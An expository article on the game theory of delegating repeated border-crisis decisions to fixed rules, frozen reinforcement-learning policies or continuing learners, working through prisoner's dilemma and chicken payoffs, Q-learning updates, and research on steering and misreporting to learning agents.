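# Learning algorithms instead of fixed rules as delegated agents in repeated crisis games

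## Crisis games, delegation and three kinds of automated agent

A crisis game is a mathematical model of a confrontation in which two rivals, usually states, repeatedly choose between holding back and pressing. What each side gains in a round depends on both choices. Political scientists have used such models since the Cold War to study how leaders threaten, retaliate and back down. A newer question is what happens when leaders delegate the choice to software, especially software that has learned its behaviour by trial and error instead of following rules people wrote in advance.

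In a simple example, two states dispute a border, and each has patrols, drones and sensors on its own side. Every hour, a program in each state decides whether to keep its units away from the line or to push across it, jam the other side's radar or fire warning shots. Before choosing again, each program receives a record of what the other side did. Engineers in one state wrote a rule that tells their program to answer every attack in kind. Engineers in the other instead ran their program through many thousands of simulated border hours and kept the behaviour that scored best.

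The two sides may then settle into restraint at the border, a stable pattern in which both hold back, or drift into escalation, in which either side presses more often or harder. Which outcome is more likely, and whether that changes when both states use learners, depends on what each state delegated.

### What the state hands over

Economists call the party that hands over a decision the principal. Here the principal is the state, and the delegate is the automated agent that decides for it.

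A fixed rule is a delegate whose response to every situation people wrote in advance. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes such systems as complicated if/then matrices. The Soviet Perimeter system, which he discusses as a Cold War case of machine-based decision-making, shows how much such a matrix can decide. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack it would notify the General Staff and look for a response; if none came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. (Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.)

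The border needs a much smaller matrix. A rule based only on the previous round has five entries, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of that round. Each entry has two options, so there are 2⁵ = 32 such rules, including "answer every attack in kind". The principal chooses the actions directly and can read the whole rule before deploying it. A rival can read it too if the principal shows it to them, which is why delegation can sometimes serve as a commitment.

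A frozen policy is trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error process that makes actions more likely when higher reward follows them. Training stops before the delegate is deployed, and its behaviour does not change after that. A principal who delegates this way picks a reward (a number for each outcome), a training setting (which opponent, how many rounds, what the delegate can observe) and a learning method, but never picks an action directly.

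Those choices can determine much of a delegate's behavior before the first round. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports that early studies often gave each player only a record of its own previous move. A border delegate designed this way cannot retaliate for an attack, because its inputs don't record the attack. On training, Horowitz points out that any algorithm meant to detect a nuclear attack would have to learn from simulated data, since no large set of real attacks exists. Real border crises are more common but still too rare to train on, so a frozen policy carries the assumptions of whoever built the simulator.

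If the delegate has a one-round memory and always takes the action with the best score, training ends in one of the same 32 rules. A rival watching the border could not tell the learned rule from a handwritten one, but nobody selected the learned rule. In larger systems, a neural network replaces the table of responses, so people also cannot simply read the rule.

A continuing learner keeps changing its behaviour from experience after deployment. Its principal also chooses a reward, a training setting and a learning method, but does not fully control the training setting because the rival supplies part of the experience. A rival can probe a frozen policy to find out what it does. It can probe a continuing learner too, and can also teach it to behave differently. For example, the rival can retaliate reliably until pressing no longer benefits the learner, or punish resistance until yielding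 brings the highest reward.

### One game in two versions

In each round, both sides choose at the same time, and the payoffs represent how good the result is for each principal. The two versions differ only in the outcome when both sides press.

| Outcome of a round | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One presses, the other holds back | 4 for the side that presses, 1 for the other | 4 for the side that presses, 1 for the other |
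| Both press | 2 each | −10 each |

With 2 in the last row, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between individual and joint interest. Zheng and colleagues define it by two conditions. First, exploiting the other player must pay the most, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and being exploited (here 4, 3, 2 and 1), though the last two may tie. Second, two rounds of mutual cooperation must give each player more than two rounds in which they take turns exploiting each other (here 6 against 5).

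A best response is the behaviour that earns the most against a given behaviour by the other side. In this game, pressing is always the best response, because it earns 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 1 if the rival presses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of behaviours that are best responses to each other. A single round of this game has exactly one, in which both sides press and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had held back.

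Changing the 2 to −10 turns the game into chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Against a rival that holds back, pressing still earns 4 rather than 3. Against a rival that presses, holding back now earns 1 and pressing earns −10, so the best response is to hold back. A single round therefore has two equilibria in which each side makes a definite choice. In both, one side presses and the other holds back, with the roles reversed between them.

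Chicken has another equilibrium, in which both sides randomise. If the rival presses with probability p, holding back earns 3 − 2p on average and pressing earns 4 − 14p. These are equal at p = 1/12. When both sides press with that probability, neither can gain by changing only its own strategy. Each then averages about 2.83 per round, and they collide in one round out of 144 on average.

Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium of a single round in either the prisoner's dilemma or the chicken version of the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a side has no reason to hold back except what may happen in later rounds. In chicken, a side that expects the other to press holds back for fear of collision, so the danger is that each expects the other to give way and both press. A border dispute resembles the prisoner's dilemma if both states can bear mutual harassment, and chicken if mutual pressing means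 war. The two governments may not agree on which game they are in.

### What repetition can sustain

Repetition lets a side make its next move depend on the rival's last one. How much that matters depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth relative to the same payoff now. A payoff of 3 in every round forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ).

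Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma both sides hold back until someone presses, and from then on both press for ever. A side that keeps to this earns 3/(1 − δ). A side that breaks it earns 4 once and 2 in every later round, worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ) in all. Holding back is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 4 − 2δ, so δ ≥ 1/2. The offender gains one unit now and loses one unit in each later round, so it does not come out ahead if the next round counts at least half as much as this one. The threat is also credible because neither side gains by stopping alone once both press.

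The same threat fails in chicken. If both really did press for ever after an offence, each would lose 10 a round, and either could do better by giving way. But chicken has a punishment of its own, a switch to the equilibrium in which the offender yields. The offender then gets 4 once and 1 in every later round. Holding back is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ),

which reduces to 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so δ ≥ 1/3. Restraint needs less patience here because the offender loses two units a round instead of one.

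In both versions the victim presses from then on, but the offender's best reply and the victim's incentives differ. In the prisoner's dilemma the victim earns 2 a round during the punishment, less than the 3 it had before, so it has a reason to overlook the offence. In chicken it earns 4, more than under restraint, so it has a motive to read ambiguous sensor data as evidence of an offence. If each side in chicken believes the other is the offender, both press and each gets −10 a round.

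Both derivations assume that each side observes the other's moves without error and that nobody knows which round is the last. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known end, both sides press in the last round whatever came before, so nothing deters them from pressing in the round before that. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so both sides press from the start. Restraint is less fragile in Chicken, which has two equilibria where one side presses and the other yields. Near the end, each side can still threaten to punish pressing by switching to the equilibrium that is worse for the other.

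When software decides every hour or every second, δ is probably high enough to sustain restraint. A state that values next year at nine-tenths of this year and plays one round a day has a δ of about 0.9997 per round, far above both thresholds, unless there is a real chance that the crisis ends overnight. The harder problem is that restraint is one equilibrium among many. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pressing in every round is an equilibrium at any δ. Taking turns, with one side pressing in odd rounds and the other in even ones, is also an equilibrium if any departure triggers permanent pressing and δ ≥ 1/2, the same threshold as for restraint. In chicken, turn-taking is an equilibrium at any δ, because each round's play is already an equilibrium of the single-round game. The same is true when one state always presses and the other always gives way.

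The general result is called the folk theorem. If players are patient enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, provided that each player gets more on average than the minimum the other could hold it to. The thresholds therefore show that restraint is possible but give no reason to expect it over the alternatives. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) list equilibrium selection among the main challenges in their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. For learners, the outcome depends on the path that training takes.

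### How a learner updates its estimates

Many simulations of conflict games, and the best-known studies of pricing algorithms, use a reinforcement learning method called Q-learning. It stores a table with one entry for each combination of a situation s and an action a. The entry, Q(s, a), estimates the long-run reward from taking that action in that situation and the best available actions afterwards. With a one-round memory, the border delegate has four situations and two actions, so everything it has learned is stored in a table of eight numbers.

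After each round the algorithm changes one of them:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + δ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the delegate's situation after the round, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one round can move the estimate. The formula combines most of the old estimate with a little of a new one, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best option in the new situation. (Zheng and colleagues write γ instead of δ.) The principal sets α and δ along with the reward, and can make the delegate more or less patient than itself.

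Suppose both sides held back in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The table gives 30 for holding back, which is the value of permanent restraint (3/(1 − 0.9)), and 25 for pressing. The delegate now presses, for a reason explained below, and the rival holds back, so the delegate's reward is 4. The new situation is "this side pressed, the other held back". Its best entry is 22, because the rival pressed in return after the delegate pressed in earlier rounds. The bracketed term is therefore 4 + 0.9 × 22 = 23.8, and the estimate for pressing falls from 25 to 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 23.8 = 24.88.

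The estimate for pressing therefore fell, even though the round gave the highest reward in the game. If the rival had left earlier offences unanswered, the best entry in the new situation might have been 30. The bracket would then have been 4 + 27 = 31, and the estimate would have risen to 25.6. Enough unanswered offences would raise it above 30, and the delegate would then press routinely. The formula has no term for deterrence, so deterrence can affect the estimate only through the value of the situation that follows an offence, and the delegate learns that value only from offences it has committed.

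The delegate pressed, although its table favoured holding back, because it was exploring, which means deliberately trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn their value. In the common version, called ε-greedy, the delegate picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. With ε = 0.01 and two actions, half of the random picks are presses, so a delegate that has otherwise settled on restraint still presses about once in 200 rounds, for no reason that the rival could discover. This does no harm in a simulator, but at a real border with hourly rounds it would mean an unprovoked incursion about every eight days. If the rival follows a fixed rule that never forgives, a single incursion ends restraint permanently.

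A delegate with a frozen policy can stop exploring once it leaves the simulator, but one that keeps learning cannot stop as easily, because it would no longer find out what the actions it has stopped taking would now earn. If the rival is also learning, each delegate has to estimate the value of its actions against an opponent whose behaviour keeps changing. Albrecht and colleagues call this non-stationarity and also list it among the field's main challenges. Larger systems that replace the table with a neural network, or learn what to do directly without scoring each action, have the same problem.

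### How far states delegate today

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, separate two ways in which AI could enter a state's decision to use force. In automated self-defence, the machine acts by itself. Their examples are automated responses to cyber attacks, and autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles whose encounters escalate unintentionally. In decision support, the software predicts or recommends, and people make the final choice. Only automated self-defence is delegation in the full sense of the border example. Erskine and Miller forecast that existing AI systems will soon contribute more directly to decisions to use force, and call this inevitable.

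Delegation has gone further on the battlefield, where the decision is narrower. Once activated, autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further approval, and the person who activated one may not know what it will strike or when. In November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) cited growing reports that militaries are testing and deploying them. Outsiders find it hard to tell how much militaries delegate to these weapons, because public information often doesn't show how far people took part in a given attack, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes. Later that month, states agreed on a two-year process to draft an international instrument but did not decide whether it will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

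US policy is moving towards more delegation, though official statements still put people in charge. In targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, the Pentagon describes humans as currently initiating actions and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapons. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, concerned that a hurried revision could curtail human judgement over the use of force. On 30 September the defence secretary announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to The Straits Times'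 *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command remains a concept, with a pathway due by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

States have been most willing to promise limits on delegation when it comes to nuclear decisions. Horowitz records public pledges by four nuclear powers (China, France, Britain and the United States) to keep AI out of the key decisions about nuclear weapons, and he calls the evidence on how militaries will use AI in their nuclear systems nascent at best. A learning algorithm that decides each round whether a state presses or holds back is for now part of what Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, calls "a radical future". He doubts that leaders will ever hand over such choices completely, but he also imagines them afraid to take back control once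 the exchange runs at machine speed.

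## What theory says about delegating to a learner

The best-known result in the theory of delegation is that a principal can gain by appointing a delegate whose aims differ from its own. The idea goes back to Thomas Schelling, who argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a side can strengthen its position by visibly giving up some of its options. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* mentions the usual example of a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel where the other driver can see it.

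Appointing the right delegate can have the same effect. Suppose one state in the border dispute, with chicken payoffs, appoints a commander who assigns a value of 2 to a round in which both sides press, although the state loses 10 in such a round. This commander has the preferences of a player in the prisoner's dilemma and presses whatever the rival does. A rival that knows this does best to hold back, and the state gets 4 a round. A commander who feared a collision as much as the state does might have backed down first.

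Vickers (1985) and Fershtman and Judd (1987) applied the argument to firms. Owners who pay a manager partly for sales, not just profit, get a manager who produces more than a profit-maximiser would. A competitor that expects the extra output cuts its own. But the competitor's owners have the same incentive, and if both firms appoint aggressive managers, both can earn less than if neither had. Choosing whom to appoint at the border is likewise a game of chicken, because if both states choose reckless commanders, both press in every round and each loses 10 every time.

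The argument for delegation normally requires the rival to know of the appointment and to believe that the principal will not overrule the delegate. A rival has no reason to give way to a reckless commander if it thinks the commander is cautious. *Unobserved Delegation* describes exceptions, which depend on whether the principal sets the delegate's incentives or instructions, whether the game is repeated, and how likely the rival is to find out.

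### What a fixed rule teaches a learner

A fixed rule suits this argument because it commits the state to actions. A state that delegates to a learner commits only to a reward and a learning rule, and the learner's actions depend partly on its opponent.

In chicken, an opponent that presses in every round teaches a learner to yield. The learner gets 1 for holding back against it and −10 for pressing. If the learner's table starts at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, the first collision in any situation lowers the entry for pressing there to −1, while holding back raises its own entry above zero. From then on the learner yields, except when it explores. If exploration makes it press once in 200 rounds, the opponent averages 4 − 14/200 = 3.93, well above the 3 it would get from mutual restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same opponent teaches the learner to press, which is always the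 best response there. Both sides then get 2 a round, so the opponent gains nothing by always pressing.

An opponent playing tit for tat starts by holding back and then copies the learner's last move. In the prisoner's dilemma, pressing earns the learner 1 more in the current round, whether the opponent is holding back (4 instead of 3) or pressing (2 instead of 1). The opponent then presses in the next round, which lowers the learner's payoff in that round by 2 whatever the learner does. Holding back is at least as good as pressing if 2δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/2. With δ = 0.9, holding back after a peaceful round is worth 30, while pressing once and then holding back is worth 29.2.

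The temptation is different in chicken, where the learner's best way to exploit tit for tat is to alternate between pressing and yielding, earning 4 and then 1. Steady restraint is at least as good if 3 + 3δ ≥ 4 + δ, which gives the same threshold of δ ≥ 1/2.

A learner needs one round of memory to learn to hold back against tit for tat. Suppose both sides have been pressing in the prisoner's dilemma, and a learner without memory holds back once. It earns 1, less than the 2 it was getting. Tit for tat holds back in the next round, but by then the learner has gone back to pressing, so it earns 4 and credits the 4 to pressing. *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) calls such situations Q-traps and shows that even against a simple randomised version of tit for tat, a Q-learner that cannot observe the relevant situation may never get close to the best strategy, however much it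 explores.

A fixed rule can therefore train a learner, and the state that picks the rule has some choice over what the learner becomes. Two learners have no fixed teacher. As *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) explains, Q-learning converges on the best response if the opponents' strategies stay fixed, but nothing guarantees that it converges when all the agents are learning. In chicken, one learner might happen to press in a few early rounds while the other holds back. The first then learns that pressing pays and the second that yielding is safer, and each one's behaviour reinforces the other's. With different luck the roles would be reversed. (Some algorithms take the rival's learning into account, but a standard Q-learner treats the rival as part of its surroundings.)

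An opponent that teaches a learner to yield by always pressing is also harmed by every collision. This hardly matters in a simulator, but at a real border one collision may mean war, so a learner that has not already learned to yield may not get another chance to learn.

### Misreporting aims to one's own agent

In the classic argument, the principal picks a delegate whose preferences differ from its own, but a principal using software can instead enter payoffs that differ from its own. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, analyse this as a game between users who each report some of their payoffs to a learning agent. The agents then play each other for very many rounds, and each user's result is the average of their true payoffs.

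The agents in this model minimise regret, which is the gap between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round against the same moves by the other side. A regret-minimising algorithm brings the average gap per round towards zero. Kolumbus and Nisan prove their results for games in which the long-run averages of any such agents must converge to one known equilibrium.

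The choice of learning method can rule out restraint before the first round. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent whose average regret goes to zero ends up holding back in almost no rounds, because whenever it holds back, pressing would have earned 1 more against the same move by the rival. Regret takes the rival's moves as given, so it does not account for retaliation. A Q-learner with memory can at least learn that pressing leads to a worse situation.

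Kolumbus and Nisan's first example applies readily to the border. One state has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and the other prefers to match the first, whether by pressing or holding back. If both report their payoffs truthfully to their agents, the first state's agent learns to press, the second's learns to press in response, and the first state earns 2. If the first state instead tells its agent that holding back while the rival presses is worth 5, when the true value is 1, its agent holds back half the time on average and the rival's agent presses only a quarter of the time. This gives the first state a true payoff of 3, and it can get close to 3.5 by exaggerating further. The second state can also gain from misreporting, and once both do so the outcome approaches mutual restraint, worth 3 to the first state and 4 to the second.

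The first state gains because its agent appears soft, which changes what the rival's agent learns. This does not work if both states have prisoner's dilemma payoffs, because a truthfully instructed rival agent then learns to press no matter how the first state's agent behaves.

Chicken has several equilibria, so their theorems do not cover it directly, but a misreport can turn it into a game with only one. If a state tells its agent that a collision is worth 2, the agent always presses, and the rival's agent learns to yield. This has the same effect as appointing a reckless commander, except that the rival does not have to know about the appointment. Its agent learns from play what a human opponent would have learned from an announcement. If both states misreport in this way, both agents press in every round and each state loses 10. Neither agent can learn to yield until someone corrects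 its reported payoffs, under which pressing earns 2 and yielding earns 1.

Kolumbus and Nisan's market example shows a milder version of this trap. Two firms choose how much to produce, and each tells its agent its production cost. If the true cost is 1/2 per unit and both report honestly, each firm earns 1/36. If one firm reports 3/8, its agent produces more, the other agent cuts back, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32. But when both firms misreport as well as they can, both report 2/5, both agents overproduce, and each firm earns only 1/50. This is close to the old result about managers, with a reported cost in place of a pay contract. Misreporting does not always hurt both firms. A firm with much lower costs than its rival can understate them enough to drive the rival out of the market, and it then earns at least as much as under honest reporting.

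In another class of games, one side wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, as when a patrol and an infiltrator each choose between two crossings. Misreporting makes no difference to the payoffs in these games if both users do it optimally. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, honest reports give the two users payoffs of 1/5 and 1/3. Either could gain by misreporting alone, but when both misreport optimally, they get 1/5 and 1/3 again. Depending on the payoffs of the game, misreporting can thus lead to restraint, harm both sides, or change nothing. A government deciding what to enter for the cost of a collision would have to know which game it is in and what the other side is entering.

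### Steering a rival's learner

A state can also leave its own agent honest and manipulate the rival's. *Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) studies a sophisticated player facing a simple Q-learner with no memory, which keeps a table estimating only the immediate payoff of each action. The sophisticated player knows the game and the rival's learning algorithm and sees every move, so it can recompute the rival's table after each round and plan its own moves according to how they will change that table.

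The border payoffs show how this could work in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the learner estimates that pressing earns 2, based on an earlier spell in which both sides pressed. If the steering state now presses in a share x of rounds, holding back earns the learner 3 − 2x on average, which stays above 2 as long as x is below one half. The steering state can therefore press in just under half the rounds and average nearly 3.5, while the learner keeps holding back and averages little more than 2. If the learner tries pressing and gets 4, its estimate for pressing rises, and the steering state has to press for a while to bring it down again.

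In Arslantas and colleagues' simulations, two of these Q-learners cooperated 95% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma. When a steering player replaced one of them, cooperation fell to 60%, and that player's discounted payoff roughly doubled, from 0.1041 to 0.2051. But in a three-player game where everyone's interests coincided, one steering player raised the average payoff of all three from 0.1593 to 0.2396.

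These results are an upper limit on how well a player can steer a learner, since they assume the steering player knows the rival's algorithm and payoffs perfectly. A state in a crisis would rarely know either. A learner with memory is also harder to steer than one that keeps only two numbers. Still, an agent that keeps learning gives rivals a reason to spy on its code, and a leaked algorithm would be more useful to them than a leaked list of past moves.

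Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, ask how much a player can earn against a learner in general. Their "principal" is the player who faces the learner, not the one who deployed it. They compare the principal's earnings with the Stackelberg value, the most it could earn if it announced a binding strategy and the other side gave its best response. For a single round of the border game, the Stackelberg value is 4 in chicken, earned by committing to press, and 2 in the prisoner's dilemma.

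Lin and Chen prove that, by repeating one fixed strategy, the principal can earn almost the Stackelberg value against any learner whose average regret goes to zero. The principal needs no power to commit and does not have to know the algorithm, only a bound on the learner's regret. The proof assumes that the learner has no action that is always worse than some alternative, which is true in chicken but not in the prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, the strategy works because the learner adds 11 to its regret every time it presses against an opponent that always presses, so a learner with low regret cannot do it often. The guarantee is for long-run averages, so it is worth little in a crisis of twenty rounds.

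Whether the principal can earn more than the Stackelberg value depends on the learner. Some algorithms also have low swap regret, meaning that they could not have gained much by replacing one action with another every time they chose it, such as pressing whenever they held back. Lin and Chen show that a principal facing such an algorithm cannot beat the Stackelberg value by more than a vanishing amount, even if it knows the algorithm and keeps changing its strategy. The result requires that the learner has no private information.

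Mean-based learners, which favour the action with the best total record so far, have no such protection. In Lin and Chen's example, a sender sees which of two conditions holds and sends a signal to a learner, which then chooses an action. The sender gives the signals one meaning for the first half of the game and swaps them for the second. The learner's old totals outweigh its new experience for much of the second half, and the sender profits. A state could do something similar by announcing its border exercises truthfully for months and then using the same announcement to cover an incursion. A defence ministry that wants its agent to keep learning should therefore ask about the agent's swap regret as well as its average score.

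### Choosing the learner as a move in the game

If learners differ in how well they do against each other, choosing one is a strategic decision. Compte models this choice in a paper whose earlier versions were titled "Q-based equilibria". His players use Q-learning without memory, but each adds a fixed bias, such as a bonus for cooperating, to the estimates before the algorithm picks the best action. Compte looks for pairs of biases in which each player's choice gives that player the highest long-run payoff against the other's.

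Compte finds that these equilibrium biases can strongly favour cooperation. Unbiased learners in his prisoner's dilemma alternate between good phases, with frequent cooperation, and long bad phases, in which both mostly defect. They escape a bad phase only if both try cooperating at about the same time. A bias towards cooperation lowers a player's payoff in the good phases but makes the bad ones rarer and shorter, so each player can gain overall by biasing its own learner this way. The bias cannot be too strong, because an ordinary Q-learner will learn to exploit an opponent that cooperates regardless. He also warns that a player might instead gain by biasing its learner against cooperation, if the cooperation survives.

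Bad phases are harder to leave when random disturbances affect each side separately, as they would for two states with different sensors and different false alarms. According to Compte, such states would also have the most to gain from some built-in leniency, though he notes that players may not discover this for themselves.

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, widen the choice to include both a policy trained in advance and a rule for changing it during play, with the option of leaving it fixed. Their introductory example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with two starting policies: tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. An opponent that always defects can exploit it but gains nothing lasting against tit for tat. In the equilibrium they find, the win-stay, lose-shift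 player keeps learning, the tit-for-tat player keeps its policy fixed, and the two end up cooperating.

These are the teacher and learner roles from the border game, but here they result from both sides' choices. This is only a toy example with a handful of strategies, but the division of roles makes sense in the prisoner's dilemma, where a learner taught by tit for tat and its teacher each get 3 a round. In chicken, however, the side that always presses gets 4 and the side that learns gets 1, so each state would like to convince the other that its own delegate has stopped learning. If both delegates have stopped learning and both always press, neither can end the collisions.

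A state that delegates to a Q-learner also chooses the learner's starting table of values. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion; Q-learning, Gradient Learning, and the Folk Theorem* (2024) proves that, with suitable starting values, Q-learners' payoffs will very probably stay close to a chosen target. The result shows what learners can sustain, as the folk theorem does for ordinary players. It does not predict restraint between two states that set their starting values separately and in secret.

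### Frozen policies as commitments

As far as commitment goes, a frozen policy is just a complicated fixed rule, and learning makes no difference once training is over. A rival cannot teach the policy to yield, and a learner that plays against it adapts to a policy that does not change. A state that deploys a frozen policy of pressing in every round is as committed as one whose engineers wrote that rule by hand.

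But the engineers who trained the policy, unlike those who wrote the rule, may not know what they have committed to. Suppose they train a delegate with one round of memory against tit for tat, with δ = 0.9, and then freeze it. During training they see almost unbroken restraint and may conclude that the delegate reciprocates. The best response to tit for tat, though, is to hold back in all four situations, even when the rival has just pressed, so a perfectly trained delegate always holds back. Against a rival that always presses, it earns 1 a round for as long as it stays in service, while the rival earns 4.

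A delegate trained against an opponent that always presses never encounters two of the four situations, those in which the rival has just held back, so its entries for them keep their starting values. Its response to a rival's first peaceful move would therefore depend on values that perhaps no one chose with that move in mind.

An engineer could find both faults by reading a table of eight numbers, but would have to test a neural network against opponents it did not train with. In a study of pricing, Luo and colleagues found that two Q-learning policies trained separately, then paired without further learning, can earn less than under ordinary competition. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), who also studied pricing, report in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* that cooperation learned in training consistently broke down in their test environments. Cooperation became more robust when they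 restricted the strategies available to the algorithms, because the policies then fitted their training partners less closely, so a simpler delegate may be the better commitment.

The rival has a similar problem. Leskelä defines the ability to commit as the ability to give others the same picture of one's future behaviour that one has oneself, and doubts that large trained systems will be transparent enough for others to verify. A state that delegates to an opaque frozen policy may not have an accurate picture itself. Letting the rival inspect the whole network might not show what the delegate will do in a crisis, and a rival that probes the delegate at the border may find out before the state does.

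## Simulations of learners in simple conflict games

When both states deploy learners, each adapts to an opponent that is also changing, and researchers have relied mainly on simulations to find out how such pairs end up behaving. In an early study, Sandholm and Crites (1996) paired Q-learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. All learned to play optimally against tit for tat, but they had trouble when playing one another. The learners that did best had more past rounds as input and explored for longer. Later studies help explain why memory and exploration matter, but also show that neither guarantees restraint.

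### Why learners without memory end up pressing

A learner without memory estimates what holding back and pressing each earn in a single round. Dolgopolov (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that without exploration two such learners can settle into only two outcomes, both holding back or both pressing. Once they explore, which outcome lasts depends on how much exploration it takes to disrupt each one.

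Suppose both sides are holding back in the border game (payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1), with a learning rate of 0.1, and each estimates a payoff of 3 for holding back and 2 for pressing. Side A explores by pressing once. It earns 4, and its estimate for pressing rises to 2.2. Side B earns 1 in that round, but its estimate for holding back recovers during the peaceful rounds that follow. A's estimate for pressing stays at 2.2 during those rounds, because A updates it only when it presses. After seven such explorations, the estimate passes 3, and A presses routinely.

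B now earns 1 in each round it holds back. After about seven such rounds, its estimate for holding back is below 2, so B starts pressing too. It never stops, because pressing always earns at least 2. A's estimate for holding back is still 3, so A holds back again when its earnings from pressing drop. But holding back against a rival that presses earns only 1, so A soon returns to pressing permanently.

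Mutual pressing is much harder to disrupt. Suppose each side estimates that pressing earns 2 and holding back earns 1. If A alone tries holding back, it earns 1, so its estimate doesn't change. The estimate for holding back rises only if both sides try it in the same round, and one such round raises it only to 1.2. If each side tries holding back once in 200 rounds, both will try it together about once in 40,000 rounds, and the attempts each makes alone in between will bring its estimate back down to about 1.

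One side can end mutual restraint by itself, but to end mutual pressing, both sides must depart from it at the same time, several times. Dolgopolov shows that, because of this difference, mutual pressing is the only state that survives in the long run under ε-greedy exploration as exploration becomes rarer.

A different way of exploring can change the result. Under logit exploration, a learner tries the worse-looking action more often when the two estimates are close together. Let R be the payoff from mutual restraint and P the payoff from mutual pressing. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the successive estimates for holding back as joint attempts raise it from the exploited side's payoff towards P. Two identical learners end in restraint if

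2 · [(P − q₁) + (P − q₂) + …] < R − P,

where the sum stops once the estimate reaches P. The left side measures how unlikely the learners are to climb out of mutual pressing, and the right side how unlikely they are to fall out of restraint. With the border payoffs, the first term on the left is already 2 · (2 − 1) = 2, while the right side is 1, so the learners end up pressing at any learning rate.

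If the payoff for mutual pressing were 1.4 instead of 2, the left side would be 1.24 and the right side 1.6, and the learners would settle on restraint. Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 would raise the left side to about 9 and bring back mutual pressing. Memoryless learners therefore settle on restraint only if mutual pressing is nearly as bad as being exploited and they learn fast.

These results describe the very long run, and restraint can last a long time before it fails. In the example above, A needs about 1,400 rounds, or about two months at one round an hour, to make its seven exploratory presses. Arslantas and colleagues' simulation of two memoryless learners also looked peaceful.

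Researchers disagree about how exploration affects these peaceful spells. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) developed a theory in which memoryless learners fall into cooperative cycles, and less exploration makes cooperation more common. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) attributes such cycles to correlated errors in the two learners' estimates, which persist when exploration is infrequent. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) tested the theory in simulated prisoner's dilemmas and mostly found the opposite. Cutting the exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.00001 reduced cooperation except where the payoffs favoured it most, and slower learning also made cooperation harder to sustain. A state that saw a calm period in its simulations would have little reason to expect the calm to last.

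### What memory, patience and exploration change

A learner that remembers one round can discover that an offence brings retaliation. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this leads to restraint. In its prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 50 for exploiting the other side, 25 when both press and 12 when exploited. The reward for mutual restraint is 32, 40 or 48, depending on the version. Multiplied by 12.5, the border game's payoffs become 50, 37.5, 25 and 12.5, so its reward for mutual restraint falls between those in the 32 and 40 versions.

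A thousand pairs of Q-learners trained for each combination of settings. The learners explored less over time, and training stopped once neither had changed its policy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. Each pair then played 1,000 rounds with frozen policies.

Patience and a higher reward both made restraint more common, but the learners needed far more of each than the equilibrium thresholds suggest. With a reward of 40, the threat of permanent pressing can sustain restraint at any δ of 0.4 or more. But at δ = 0.75 the learners held back in only 0.35% of rounds, while people playing the same game in laboratories did so in about 60%. At δ = 0.9 the learners held back in about 40% of rounds, and always pressing was still the strategy they learned most often. In the baseline settings, no combination of patience and reward made them hold back in more than 60% of rounds.

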